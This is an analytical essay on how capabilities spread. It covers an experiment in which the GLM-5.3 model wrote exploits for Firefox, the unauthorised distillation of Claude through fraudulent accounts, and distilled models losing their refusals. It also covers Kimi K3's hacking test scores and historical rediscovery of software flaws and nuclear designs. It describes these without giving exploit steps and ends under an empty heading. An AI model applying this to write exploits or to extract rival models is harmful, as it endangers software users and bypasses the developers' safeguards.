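Braun and Kerschbaumer, who work on Firefox's security, say that Mozilla has released new versions faster since September 2026 to get security fixes to users sooner. Chrome also now updates weekly. Faster releases shorten the time an exploit stays useful, but the six versions in Epoch's experiment came out after releases had already sped up. If a fix is public for seven days before it ships and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, the attacker still has five days to use it.

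Keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend, would help more because it would remove the period when a fix is public but users can't yet install it. This is harder for projects whose contributors review and test code in public. Even a short exposure may be too long, since people already watch for such changes. KIberblick mentions a case from August 2026 in which somebody scanned a security fix ten minutes after a maintainer of the programming language OCaml proposed it.

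On 29 October, Mozilla announced another measure, to avoid having fixes for two layers of Firefox's defences visible at the same time (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*). An attacker who takes over the part of Firefox that handles a web page usually needs another flaw to escape the compartment in which that part runs. If the two fixes aren't visible together, an attacker who works out one flaw from its fix has fewer clues to the other. This should help against attackers who depend on such clues, but it would have helped less against GLM-5.3's attacks on the most recent versions, where the model repeatedly found the missing flaw without a published fix.

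Finding and repairing flaws faster is still worthwhile, because a repaired flaw eventually stops being useful to anyone. Mozilla uses frontier models for this, and Anthropic and OpenAI give selected defenders early access to their models for the same purpose. But attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix and exploit it until users install the update, so a vendor that finds flaws faster than it can distribute fixes may temporarily put its users at greater risk. Epoch's researchers were particularly worried about home routers and mobile phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to reach people.

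### Copying an exploit and learning to write them

A copied exploit works only on systems that still have the flaw, and their number falls as owners install the patch. A criminal who downloaded EternalBlue in April 2017 could break into a great many computers that spring, but was hardly any better at finding the next flaw. A person who can write exploits can start again after each patch. When Firefox 159.0 came out, someone who had only Epoch's attacks on recent versions could not have used them against anyone who installed the update. Someone with GLM-5.3 could have started developing an attack on 159.0 that same day, though perhaps with less chance of success.

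Rebuilding an exploit through reverse engineering has traditionally taken much of the skill needed to write one. The Buckeye group already had that skill. Symantec links it to attacks in 2010 and 2014 that used flaws unknown to the software's makers, and within six months of the first known use of its Bemstour tool, Buckeye had improved the tool to attack more kinds of Windows machine. A captured tool may have saved such a group months of work or shown it a flaw it would otherwise have missed, but most criminals could have done little with the same network recording.

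In Epoch's experiment, GLM-5.3 supplied much of that skill. The researchers still had to prepare the environment, but they did not tell the model which fix to study or how to exploit the flaw it repaired. Once someone has built and shared a similar set-up, a less skilled person could use it for as long as the model can get past the target's defences. Vendors can respond to a particular exploit by repairing the flaw it uses, but they cannot stop the ability to write exploits from spreading. They can only leave fewer flaws to find and get each repair to users sooner.

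## Training a model on another model's answers

A closed AI model has to answer its customers, just as an exploit has to reach its targets to work. Each answer is a small example of how the model behaves. Distillation uses such examples from one model, called the teacher, to train another, called the student.

Most distillation is a normal business practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. It also accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Since then, the American and Chinese governments have argued over how much of Chinese models' ability comes from American models. The answer depends partly on how much a model can learn from another model's answers.

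### From questions to a trained student

In a small 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the student model, on answers from OpenAI's o1, the teacher. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and compiled 10,750 training examples in two languages, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Training on such examples adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to give the teacher's answer to the same question, and it may also become more likely to give a good answer to a similar one.

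According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the hardest step today is often finding good questions. Collecting the answers may be easy by comparison. The teacher can also invent practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

The training itself can take two forms. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Let p(v) be the probability that the teacher gives to token v at some point in a text, and q(v) the student's probability for the same token. In the original form of distillation, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student learns to match all the teacher's probabilities. Training makes the following quantity as small as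 possible, on average over the text:

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is smallest when q equals p. Suppose the text so far is "The bridge fell because of a faulty", and the teacher gives "cable" a probability of 60%, "bolt" 30% and "weld" 10%. From this one example the student can learn that "bolt" is half as likely as "cable" and that "weld" is possible.

In the other form, the student learns only from the token the teacher wrote. If that token is y, training minimises −log q(y). Training on "cable" makes the student favour "cable" but gives it no information about the probabilities the teacher assigned to "bolt" or "weld". If the teacher completed the sentence a thousand times, "cable" would turn up about 600 times and "bolt" about 300, and the average of −log q(y) would come close to the sum above. Both forms therefore train the student towards the same result,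 but learning from written text takes many more examples.

Closed services generally allow only the second form. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) explains that their customers can send any question but cannot see the probabilities behind the answer. So when people say that a company distilled Claude or GPT, they almost always mean that it trained a model on text those models wrote. Anyone with an open-weight model can compute all of its probabilities, but matching them is awkward if the two models divide text into different tokens, because the probabilities don't line up. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on an AI developers' forum, mentions several ways round this.

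### Reasoning that customers do not see

Several developers of reasoning models such as o1 hide the model's reasoning from customers or show only a summary, which withholds much of what would be useful for training another model.

Suppose a teacher multiplies 17 by 23 and shows only the answer, 391. The student has to learn to get from the question to the answer in one step. If the teacher also shows that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 3 is 51 and that the two add up to 391, the student has three small steps to imitate, and it may already be able to do each one. On a hard problem, the final answer leaves out working that can run to thousands of words and include wrong turns that the teacher corrected. Lambert thinks the collected answers would be very hard to train on without the reasoning.

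A developer can still use the answers by having the student attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that reach the teacher's answer. This takes more computing power, and it works only if the student sometimes gets the problem right without help.

Developers can also ask a teacher model to explain an answer it has already given. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek collected such explanations from Claude on a large scale, and that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. An explanation written afterwards may not match the reasoning that produced the answer, but it could still be good training material if its steps are sound.

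### Style, skill and knowledge

In 2023 many people believed that cheap distillation could make a free model as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights, including two sizes of LLaMA, on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the web. Their main dataset held roughly 50,000 conversations from one sharing site and about 37,000 shorter exchanges from other sources.

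About 70 paid raters compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and judged around 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of factual knowledge, general academic subjects and programming, the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse. Training on more conversations did not help, but using larger students did.

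Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the student models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. In one example, a student model answered a technical question with a confident opening and a tidy list, much as ChatGPT had, but every point on the list was wrong. Raters who lacked expertise or the time to check could easily miss the errors.

The same researchers also trained students on a much narrower task, using only about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble those in one test of factual knowledge. The students improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. A student could evidently learn a particular skill from a few thousand examples, but matching ChatGPT broadly would have taken a far larger and more varied collection.

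These models were small by later standards, and none of the training material contained long reasoning. Both had changed by 2025, when Muennighoff and colleagues roughly doubled a stronger Qwen model's score in competition mathematics by training it on 1,000 worked solutions. Their result is consistent with the 2023 findings. Gudibande and colleagues had argued that the quality of the model being trained mattered most, and Qwen was a strong model. Working slowly and checking each step also produces more correct answers in mathematics, whereas a confident tone doesn't make answers about history more accurate.

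Distillation seems to work best where the student has most of the necessary knowledge and needs to see how to use it. It works less well for facts the student never learned, unless the examples contain them, and for skills the questions never call on. It passes on the teacher's safeguards only if the examples include refusals of dangerous requests, and a developer can leave those out. Anthropic warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's protections.

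Opinions differ on how much distillation still adds to the best models. Developers now train on collected answers early in a long process. They then generate and filter more examples before using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Lambert argues that distillation mattered more before developers expanded this later stage, and that a teacher's answers help most when a student is starting in a field where it is weak, such as research-level physics. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start a student reasoning, but doubts that losing access to them would hold Chinese developers back much.

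Lambert reports that smaller models often teach better than the most capable ones, and that two leading open projects have struggled to improve their training recipes by switching to the strongest available models. If that holds generally, keeping the newest model from a rival would protect less than one might expect, because the rival could train on the answers of an older or open-weight model instead.

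### The American allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it was highly confident about who was behind the accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the company sought, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
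| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, control of a computer, image analysis | Data attached to the requests matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity while it was still going on. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is probably the most telling detail in the account, because it is hard to explain as normal use.

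Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders largely have to trust its identifications. It also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In the same post, it argues that the distillation it found strengthens the case for those restrictions.

The US government then took up the accusation. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official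 accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a more detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and listed the models each company had allegedly used. For instance, they said that Moonshot had taken "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and that Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026.

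According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so the original R1 cannot have been trained on GPT-5's answers. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or may have combined several periods of activity, but the list doesn't reliably show which models were used to train which. The models Moonshot allegedly distilled also include one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and query in private.

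### China's replies and the Reuters review

China's government has denied the accusations and defended the practice. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce said on 27 July that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard. It pointed out that Chinese models had appeared very soon after the American ones, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training.

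After the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

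The countercharge is true in at least one case. Thinking Machines, an American company, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. However, Kimi K2.5 is an open model, and Thinking Machines could lawfully train on its output, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. This difference affects whether a company broke its agreement, but not how much the student model learned.

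In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Besides the Shanghai project, Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They scored and refined the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI programming agents, and trained a smaller model to write such plans.

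These documents are better evidence than an accusation because in them the researchers describe their own work. They leave little doubt that Chinese researchers have trained models on American models' answers. But most of the named projects taught a smaller model one skill, and published research may differ from what a company does to build its best product. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

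An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But The Straits Times reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

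### From collected answers to a capability

To show that a student model learned a capability from a teacher model, someone has to establish that the developer collected the teacher's answers or got them from somebody else who had, that it trained the student on them, and that the student would have been noticeably worse at the task without them. Anthropic's post mainly addresses the first point and does not measure what any student gained.

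The number of answers collected is a poor substitute for such a measurement. Lambert says typical training sets contain around a million questions, and he thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have had a substantial effect. But just 1,000 worked solutions greatly improved the Qwen model's mathematics. A small, well-chosen set can have a large effect, and a company could collect 13 million answers and find most of them useless.

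Traces of a teacher in the student are also hard to interpret. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude in their output, and Lambert takes this as a sign that they were trained on Claude's answers. Researchers have more careful tests for such traces. But the web contains a lot of chatbot-written text, and Gudibande and colleagues gathered their entire main collection without querying ChatGPT. A student can therefore reproduce a teacher's patterns even if its developer never used the teacher's service.

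The most direct test would be to train the same student model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without, and compare the results. Academic researchers do this routinely with small models, but it would be very expensive for a model such as Kimi K3, and only Moonshot has the materials. Outsiders can compare release dates instead. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, which left less than seven weeks to collect answers, train on them and finish the model. Lambert therefore thinks Fable 5 probably had no influence on K3 as a teacher, which directly contradicts Kratsios and the security agencies. Moonshot could still have added some Fable data late, and an earlier Claude model could have contributed more.

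Some companies probably also depend on distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers distill because they lack good data, while those inside large technology groups can use data from the group's other businesses. On this view, a fully effective ban would hurt Moonshot more than Alibaba, even though the September advisory accuses both.

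### Kimi K3's hacking scores

Kimi K3 seemed to offer a way to test these claims because it was much better at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that people see) than at hacking. Soon after its release, it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluation company Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It records how far the model gets with each, from crashing the program to running code of an attacker's choice. The other, The Last Ones, simulates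 a company network of about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model ran an attacker's code (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the average US score on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's count of zero. Kimi K3 was still a capable attacker, completing the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

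The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain the uneven results. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit-writing. A student model trained on them might match Claude in ordinary work but fall well short in hacking. If this is right, safeguards on a closed model both stop its own users from misusing it and keep the blocked skills out of any student trained on its answers.

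The mechanism is plausible because a student model can learn only from the answers it gets. But other factors could also explain the scores. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones in hacking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's estimate that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The best American models had also just improved sharply, and AISI had warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Any model a few months behind would have looked weak beside them, whatever its developer had trained it on.

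A shortage of computing power could explain this kind of lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the most notable advances have come from the organisations with the most computing power, and finds no reason to expect developers with less to discover new methods faster. Moonshot may also have put its limited resources into coding and office work, which customers pay for, and spent little on exploits.

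Part of the contrast may come from the tests. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and Gudibande and colleagues found that human raters can greatly overestimate a student that has learned its teacher's style. Kimi K3's high rankings might therefore overstate its general ability, although people can judge a web page by looking at it more easily than they can check a list of facts. The hacking results are preliminary. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

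The scores don't show which of these explanations is right. Kimi K3's complete failure at the top level of ExploitBench is consistent with a gap in its training examples, but that is also the hardest level, where any weaker model would fail first. A better test would compare Kimi K3's performance on tasks that Claude's safeguards block with its performance on tasks of similar difficulty that they allow. If distillation were responsible, Kimi K3 should fall much further behind on the blocked tasks.

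The institutes also had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do. Ordinary customers cannot switch them off, so an attacker without special access might find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

Even if distillation left Kimi K3 with a gap, a developer can fill it without another model's answers. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a model can practise on flawed software and learn from its successes. Like Moonshot, Z.AI has been accused of distilling American models, but its GLM-5.3 still built working attacks on Firefox.

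## Independent development by others

A developer can train its model to write exploits by having it practise on flawed software, without getting anything from a rival. A researcher can also stumble on a flaw that an intelligence agency has kept secret. Better security at the rival or the agency would not stop either of them, so the value of secrecy depends on how soon others would succeed by themselves and how much it helps them to hear that somebody already has.

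### Why people make the same discovery twice

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, and historians of science have collected many similar cases. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton distinguished "multiples", which several people discover independently, from "singletons", which only one person discovers. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons are what need explaining. One of his examples was the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings stayed unknown after his death, but other people made the same discoveries.

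Merton argued that most singletons would have become multiples, but that once one researcher publishes, the others working on the problem usually stop. The historian Brooke notes that Merton supported this by pointing to how much scientists worry about being first, which would make little sense if nobody else were close.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are focused on the problem. Competing AI laboratories, which share much research and hardware, usually meet both conditions.

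Merton's evidence has gaps. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled the best-known list of multiples in 1922. It has about 150 entries, but it can't show how many discoveries nobody repeated. The claim that a singleton is a multiple cut short is also hard to disprove, because one can make it about any singleton.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for firmer evidence in more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as a multiple discovery if each displaced the same older paper, meaning roughly that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the old one. By this measure, breakthroughs tend to be multiple discoveries. However, citations can show only that two papers served the same purpose, and the people who wrote them may still have been in contact.

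In the same study, Li and colleagues found a long tail of discoveries with far more discoverers than Merton's model predicts. Merton used a Poisson distribution, which applies if every discovery has the same expected number of discoverers. If that number is m, the chance of exactly k discoverers is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!. With an average of one, 37% of possible discoveries would have no discoverer, 37% would have one, 18% two and 8% three or more. Because of the long tail, the average number of discoverers is a poor guide to how soon rivals will reach a particular result.

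Merton's claim also has no time limit. It would be true even if a century passed before someone else made the same discovery, but someone deciding whether to withhold a dangerous capability needs to know whether others are ten weeks or ten years behind.

### Knowing that something is possible

An announcement can help rivals catch up even if it contains no technical detail. Before anyone has succeeded, a research director has to allow for the chance that a project will never work. For example, a project might cost $50 million and be worth $150 million if it worked. If it seems to have a 20% chance of working, its expected value is $30 million, which is less than it costs. If a competitor's success raises that chance to 80%, the expected value becomes $120 million and the project is worth funding.

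People can also learn where to look from news of a success. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of secret software flaws, reports that experienced exploit developers can find a flaw from a mere hint that it exists in a particular piece of code. Some researchers therefore avoid discussing even hypothetical flaws. Interviewees said that finding a flaw generally takes longer than writing the exploit, which took a median of 22 days, so a hint can save a rival much of the work.

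In August 1945, Britain was holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house where hidden microphones recorded them, when they heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg at first doubted the report, and that night he greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Eight days later he gave the others a lecture with a much better estimate. He had reached it without a laboratory or secret documents, working from newspaper reports and the knowledge that his earlier reasoning must contain a mistake.

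News of the Hiroshima bombing helped Heisenberg with the theory of the bomb, but it brought him no closer to having enriched uranium. Proof that something is possible helps most when the main obstacles are doubt that it can be done and not knowing which approaches to try.

### How often two people find the same software flaw

Software flaws are one of the few areas where researchers have measured how often independent discovery happens. The rate matters to governments because an agency that keeps a flaw secret to spy leaves its own citizens exposed if somebody else finds it. Two 2017 studies tried to estimate the rate.

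Ablon and Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits from a private group of researchers. The exploits used "zero-day" flaws, which had no public patch when the group found them. Ablon and Bogart searched public records to see which flaws somebody else had since disclosed. They then calculated what share of its stock an organisation would lose at each check if it checked at regular intervals and discarded anything that had become public. The median loss was 5.76% with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. Over the full 14 years of data, about 40% of the exploits had become public.

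Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined developers' records of serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android, and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it separately. One party could be the developer's own security team. Of the 2,679 flaws, 340 met this test.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
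|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207 that a private group had turned into exploits | 2,679 serious flaws in four open-source products |
| Period | 2002–2016 | 2009–2017 |
| What counted as rediscovery | Somebody outside the group made the flaw public | A second party reported the flaw, usually before the patch came out |
| Result | 5.76% a year | 12.7% overall (OpenSSL 3.5%, Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14.0%, Android 21.9%) |

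The higher figures were originally even higher. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the version they had published that July. Some of the Chrome duplicates were repeated reports from the same person or from Google's automatic testing system. The October revision lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each.

Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the studies covered different kinds of flaws. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws that would stay useful, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such flaws tend to lie deep in the code. The other study included any serious flaw that people reported, whether or not an attacker could easily use it. Many companies also pay for such reports, which draws large numbers of researchers to the same products. About 60% of the flaws in the RAND data affected closed-source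 software, mainly Microsoft's, while the other study covered only open-source products.

The studies also measured different things. Ablon and Bogart looked at how often the public found flaws that one private group, BUSBY, already knew about. If a foreign agency had found one of these flaws and kept quiet, Ablon and Bogart would have counted it as undiscovered, so their figure may be too low for a government worried about rival agencies. Herr and colleagues could rarely see rediscoveries made after a patch came out, because people then have little reason to report the flaw, so their figure is too low as well. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries they did see came within about a month of the first report.

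The RAND data alone support more than one yearly rate. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. Assuming a constant risk, that is about 13.5% a year, more than double their headline figure of 5.76%. The 6.9-year estimate used only 127 exploits, excluding those whose status was uncertain and those that had stopped working because programmers had rewritten the code. The 5.76% is also a median of yearly results that varied widely, so a few bad years hardly affect it. A fair reading of the two studies together is between 5% and 20% a year.

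Some flaws are much easier to find than others. If all the Chrome flaws had been equally easy to find, a Poisson distribution would predict that about 6% of the rediscovered ones were rediscovered more than once. The actual share was about 20%, and around 30% for Firefox and Android. One flaw had eleven duplicate reports. A few people may have reported the same flaw under several names to collect extra rewards, but the pattern resembles the long tail that Li and colleagues found in science.

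At these rates, a single well-hidden flaw will probably stay secret for a year, but the chance of losing at least one grows with the number held. If an agency holds ten flaws and each independently has a 5.76% chance of becoming public within the year, the chance that at least one does is about 45%. At 12.7% each, it is about 74%.

Both studies also predate AI models that can search for flaws. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 found the same unpublished flaw in every attempt that needed it. If thousands of people run the same model on the same program, their discoveries will probably overlap more than those of human experts using their own methods. A result from one model and one flaw can't establish a rate, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2017 rates still hold.

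### A nuclear bomb on paper

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of independent development because building a bomb takes far more than one good idea. From 1964 to 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever state might seek the bomb next.

Two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began the work, and a third, Robert Selden, later replaced Pipkorn. Using only public sources, they were to design a bomb powerful enough to change a small country's standing with other states. They chose the more difficult of the two basic types the United States had used in 1945.

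When the physicists needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and specialists at the laboratory worked out what it would have shown and sent back the result. After about three person-years, the team had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. The physicists later said they had learned that it would probably have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima's.

The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about design gave little protection by the mid-1960s. But design was a small part of the original effort. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed and built the first bombs, accounted for about 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. More than 80% went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. The physicists at Livermore did not have to produce any material, machine any parts or assemble anything.

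The simulated experiments also spared the Livermore team the work of building equipment, getting it working and noticing when a measurement was wrong, all of which a real team would have had to do. Experienced weapons designers gave the team its answers instead. Because the laboratory tested only one team, the result can't show how often a similar team would have failed.

### Skill as an obstacle

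The Nth Country Experiment largely left out what MacKenzie and Spinardi considered most important. They based their 1995 argument partly on interviews with American weapons designers, who said that computer models could not determine whether a design would work. Designers also needed judgement, which they acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with the results of test explosions.

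The United States later lost some of its practical knowledge of how to make warheads. Around the end of the 1980s, it stopped making a classified material called Fogbank. When it needed more in the 2000s to refurbish old warheads, few written records remained and most of the people who had made it were gone. The new batches did not work properly at first. Engineers eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity that modern purification removed. The original makers had never recognised its importance. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that these problems had helped to delay the refurbishment by about a year and cost tens of millions of dollars.

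A buyer may gain little from artefacts and documents. Libya, for example, bought centrifuge equipment and weapon design papers from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, inspectors found it was still far from a bomb.

However, the Fogbank engineers did recover the process. Losing the skill caused delay and expense, but they had the money and equipment, and they knew the material could be made because their predecessors had made it.

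Critics can also reply that the most demanding designs require more skill than a state needs to build a bomb. The designers of the Hiroshima bomb were so confident in it that the United States dropped it without having tested that type. South Africa built six similarly simple bombs with a fairly small programme, then dismantled them around 1990. For a state that wants only a few crude weapons, making the fissile material is usually the greater obstacle.

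These cases suggest that a lack of skill slows independent development and sometimes causes weak programmes to fail, but rarely stops a rich and determined state permanently. They are weaker evidence about small groups, which may not have the time or money to learn by failing. They also come from a field with few skilled people, whom governments watched closely. AI researchers, by contrast, often move between companies and take what they have learned with them.

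### Falling costs and the leader's advantage

Producing nuclear material has stayed difficult for eighty years, but training an AI model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown examined the consequences of this falling cost in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They use "compute efficiency" to cover gains from both better chips and better algorithms.

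Pilz and colleagues describe two effects. Under the access effect, people can develop a particular capability that they previously could not afford. Under the performance effect, a developer gets a more capable model for the same spending. Both happen at once, so a fixed capability can spread widely while the leading developers stay just as far ahead.

If training a model with some dangerous capability costs C today, and the cost falls by a factor of g every year, a group with a budget of B can afford it after ln(C/B) ÷ ln(g) years. If C is $100 million and B is $1 million, the wait is about 4.2 years when costs fall threefold a year, and two years when they fall tenfold. At the end of those 4.2 years, a leading developer still spending $100 million on a model could train one that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

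The leaders have also been spending more. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest spenders to discover most dangerous capabilities first, which would give them and their governments some time to prepare before others catch up.

How much the leader's advantage helps depends on the danger. Staying ahead is valuable in cyber security because a defender with a much better model may find and repair software flaws before an attacker's weaker model finds them. It is worth less where harm depends on reaching a fixed level of capability. If a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, a better model elsewhere doesn't make it less useful to that person, although the better model might help others detect the pathogen or develop a treatment.

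### The models that followed GPT-3

GPT-3 is an early documented case of rivals catching up. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. In 2022 Cottier, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, compiled a database of similar models and studied nine in detail. A model counted as similar if it was a general text predictor of the same broad type and was trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 used.

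DeepMind, Google's sister company, had trained Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It did not announce Gopher until a year later, so for most of 2021 outsiders would have overestimated OpenAI's lead. In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, which was the same size as GPT-3 and which Meta described as comparable.

Cottier found that most of these developers were extending their own research, with OpenAI's paper as a guide, rather than trying to reproduce GPT-3 exactly. He concluded that the main obstacle for developers without such models was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of expertise in machine learning and engineering.

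Some attempts to match GPT-3 fell short. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that formed to replicate the model, had published research to work from and plenty of enthusiasm, but not enough chips. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Cottier also counted PanGu-α, from the Chinese company Huawei, as an apparent failure.

Training a large model required practical skill in dealing with hardware failures. During roughly two months of training OPT-175B, such failures forced Meta's team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Meta published the team's logbook, which put some of this skill in writing for other developers.

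These models' developers had read OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, so their work was not strictly causally independent of GPT-3, but they did not need its weights or its answers. Better security at OpenAI would not have stopped them, though not publishing the paper might have slowed some of them down.

### From o1 to R1

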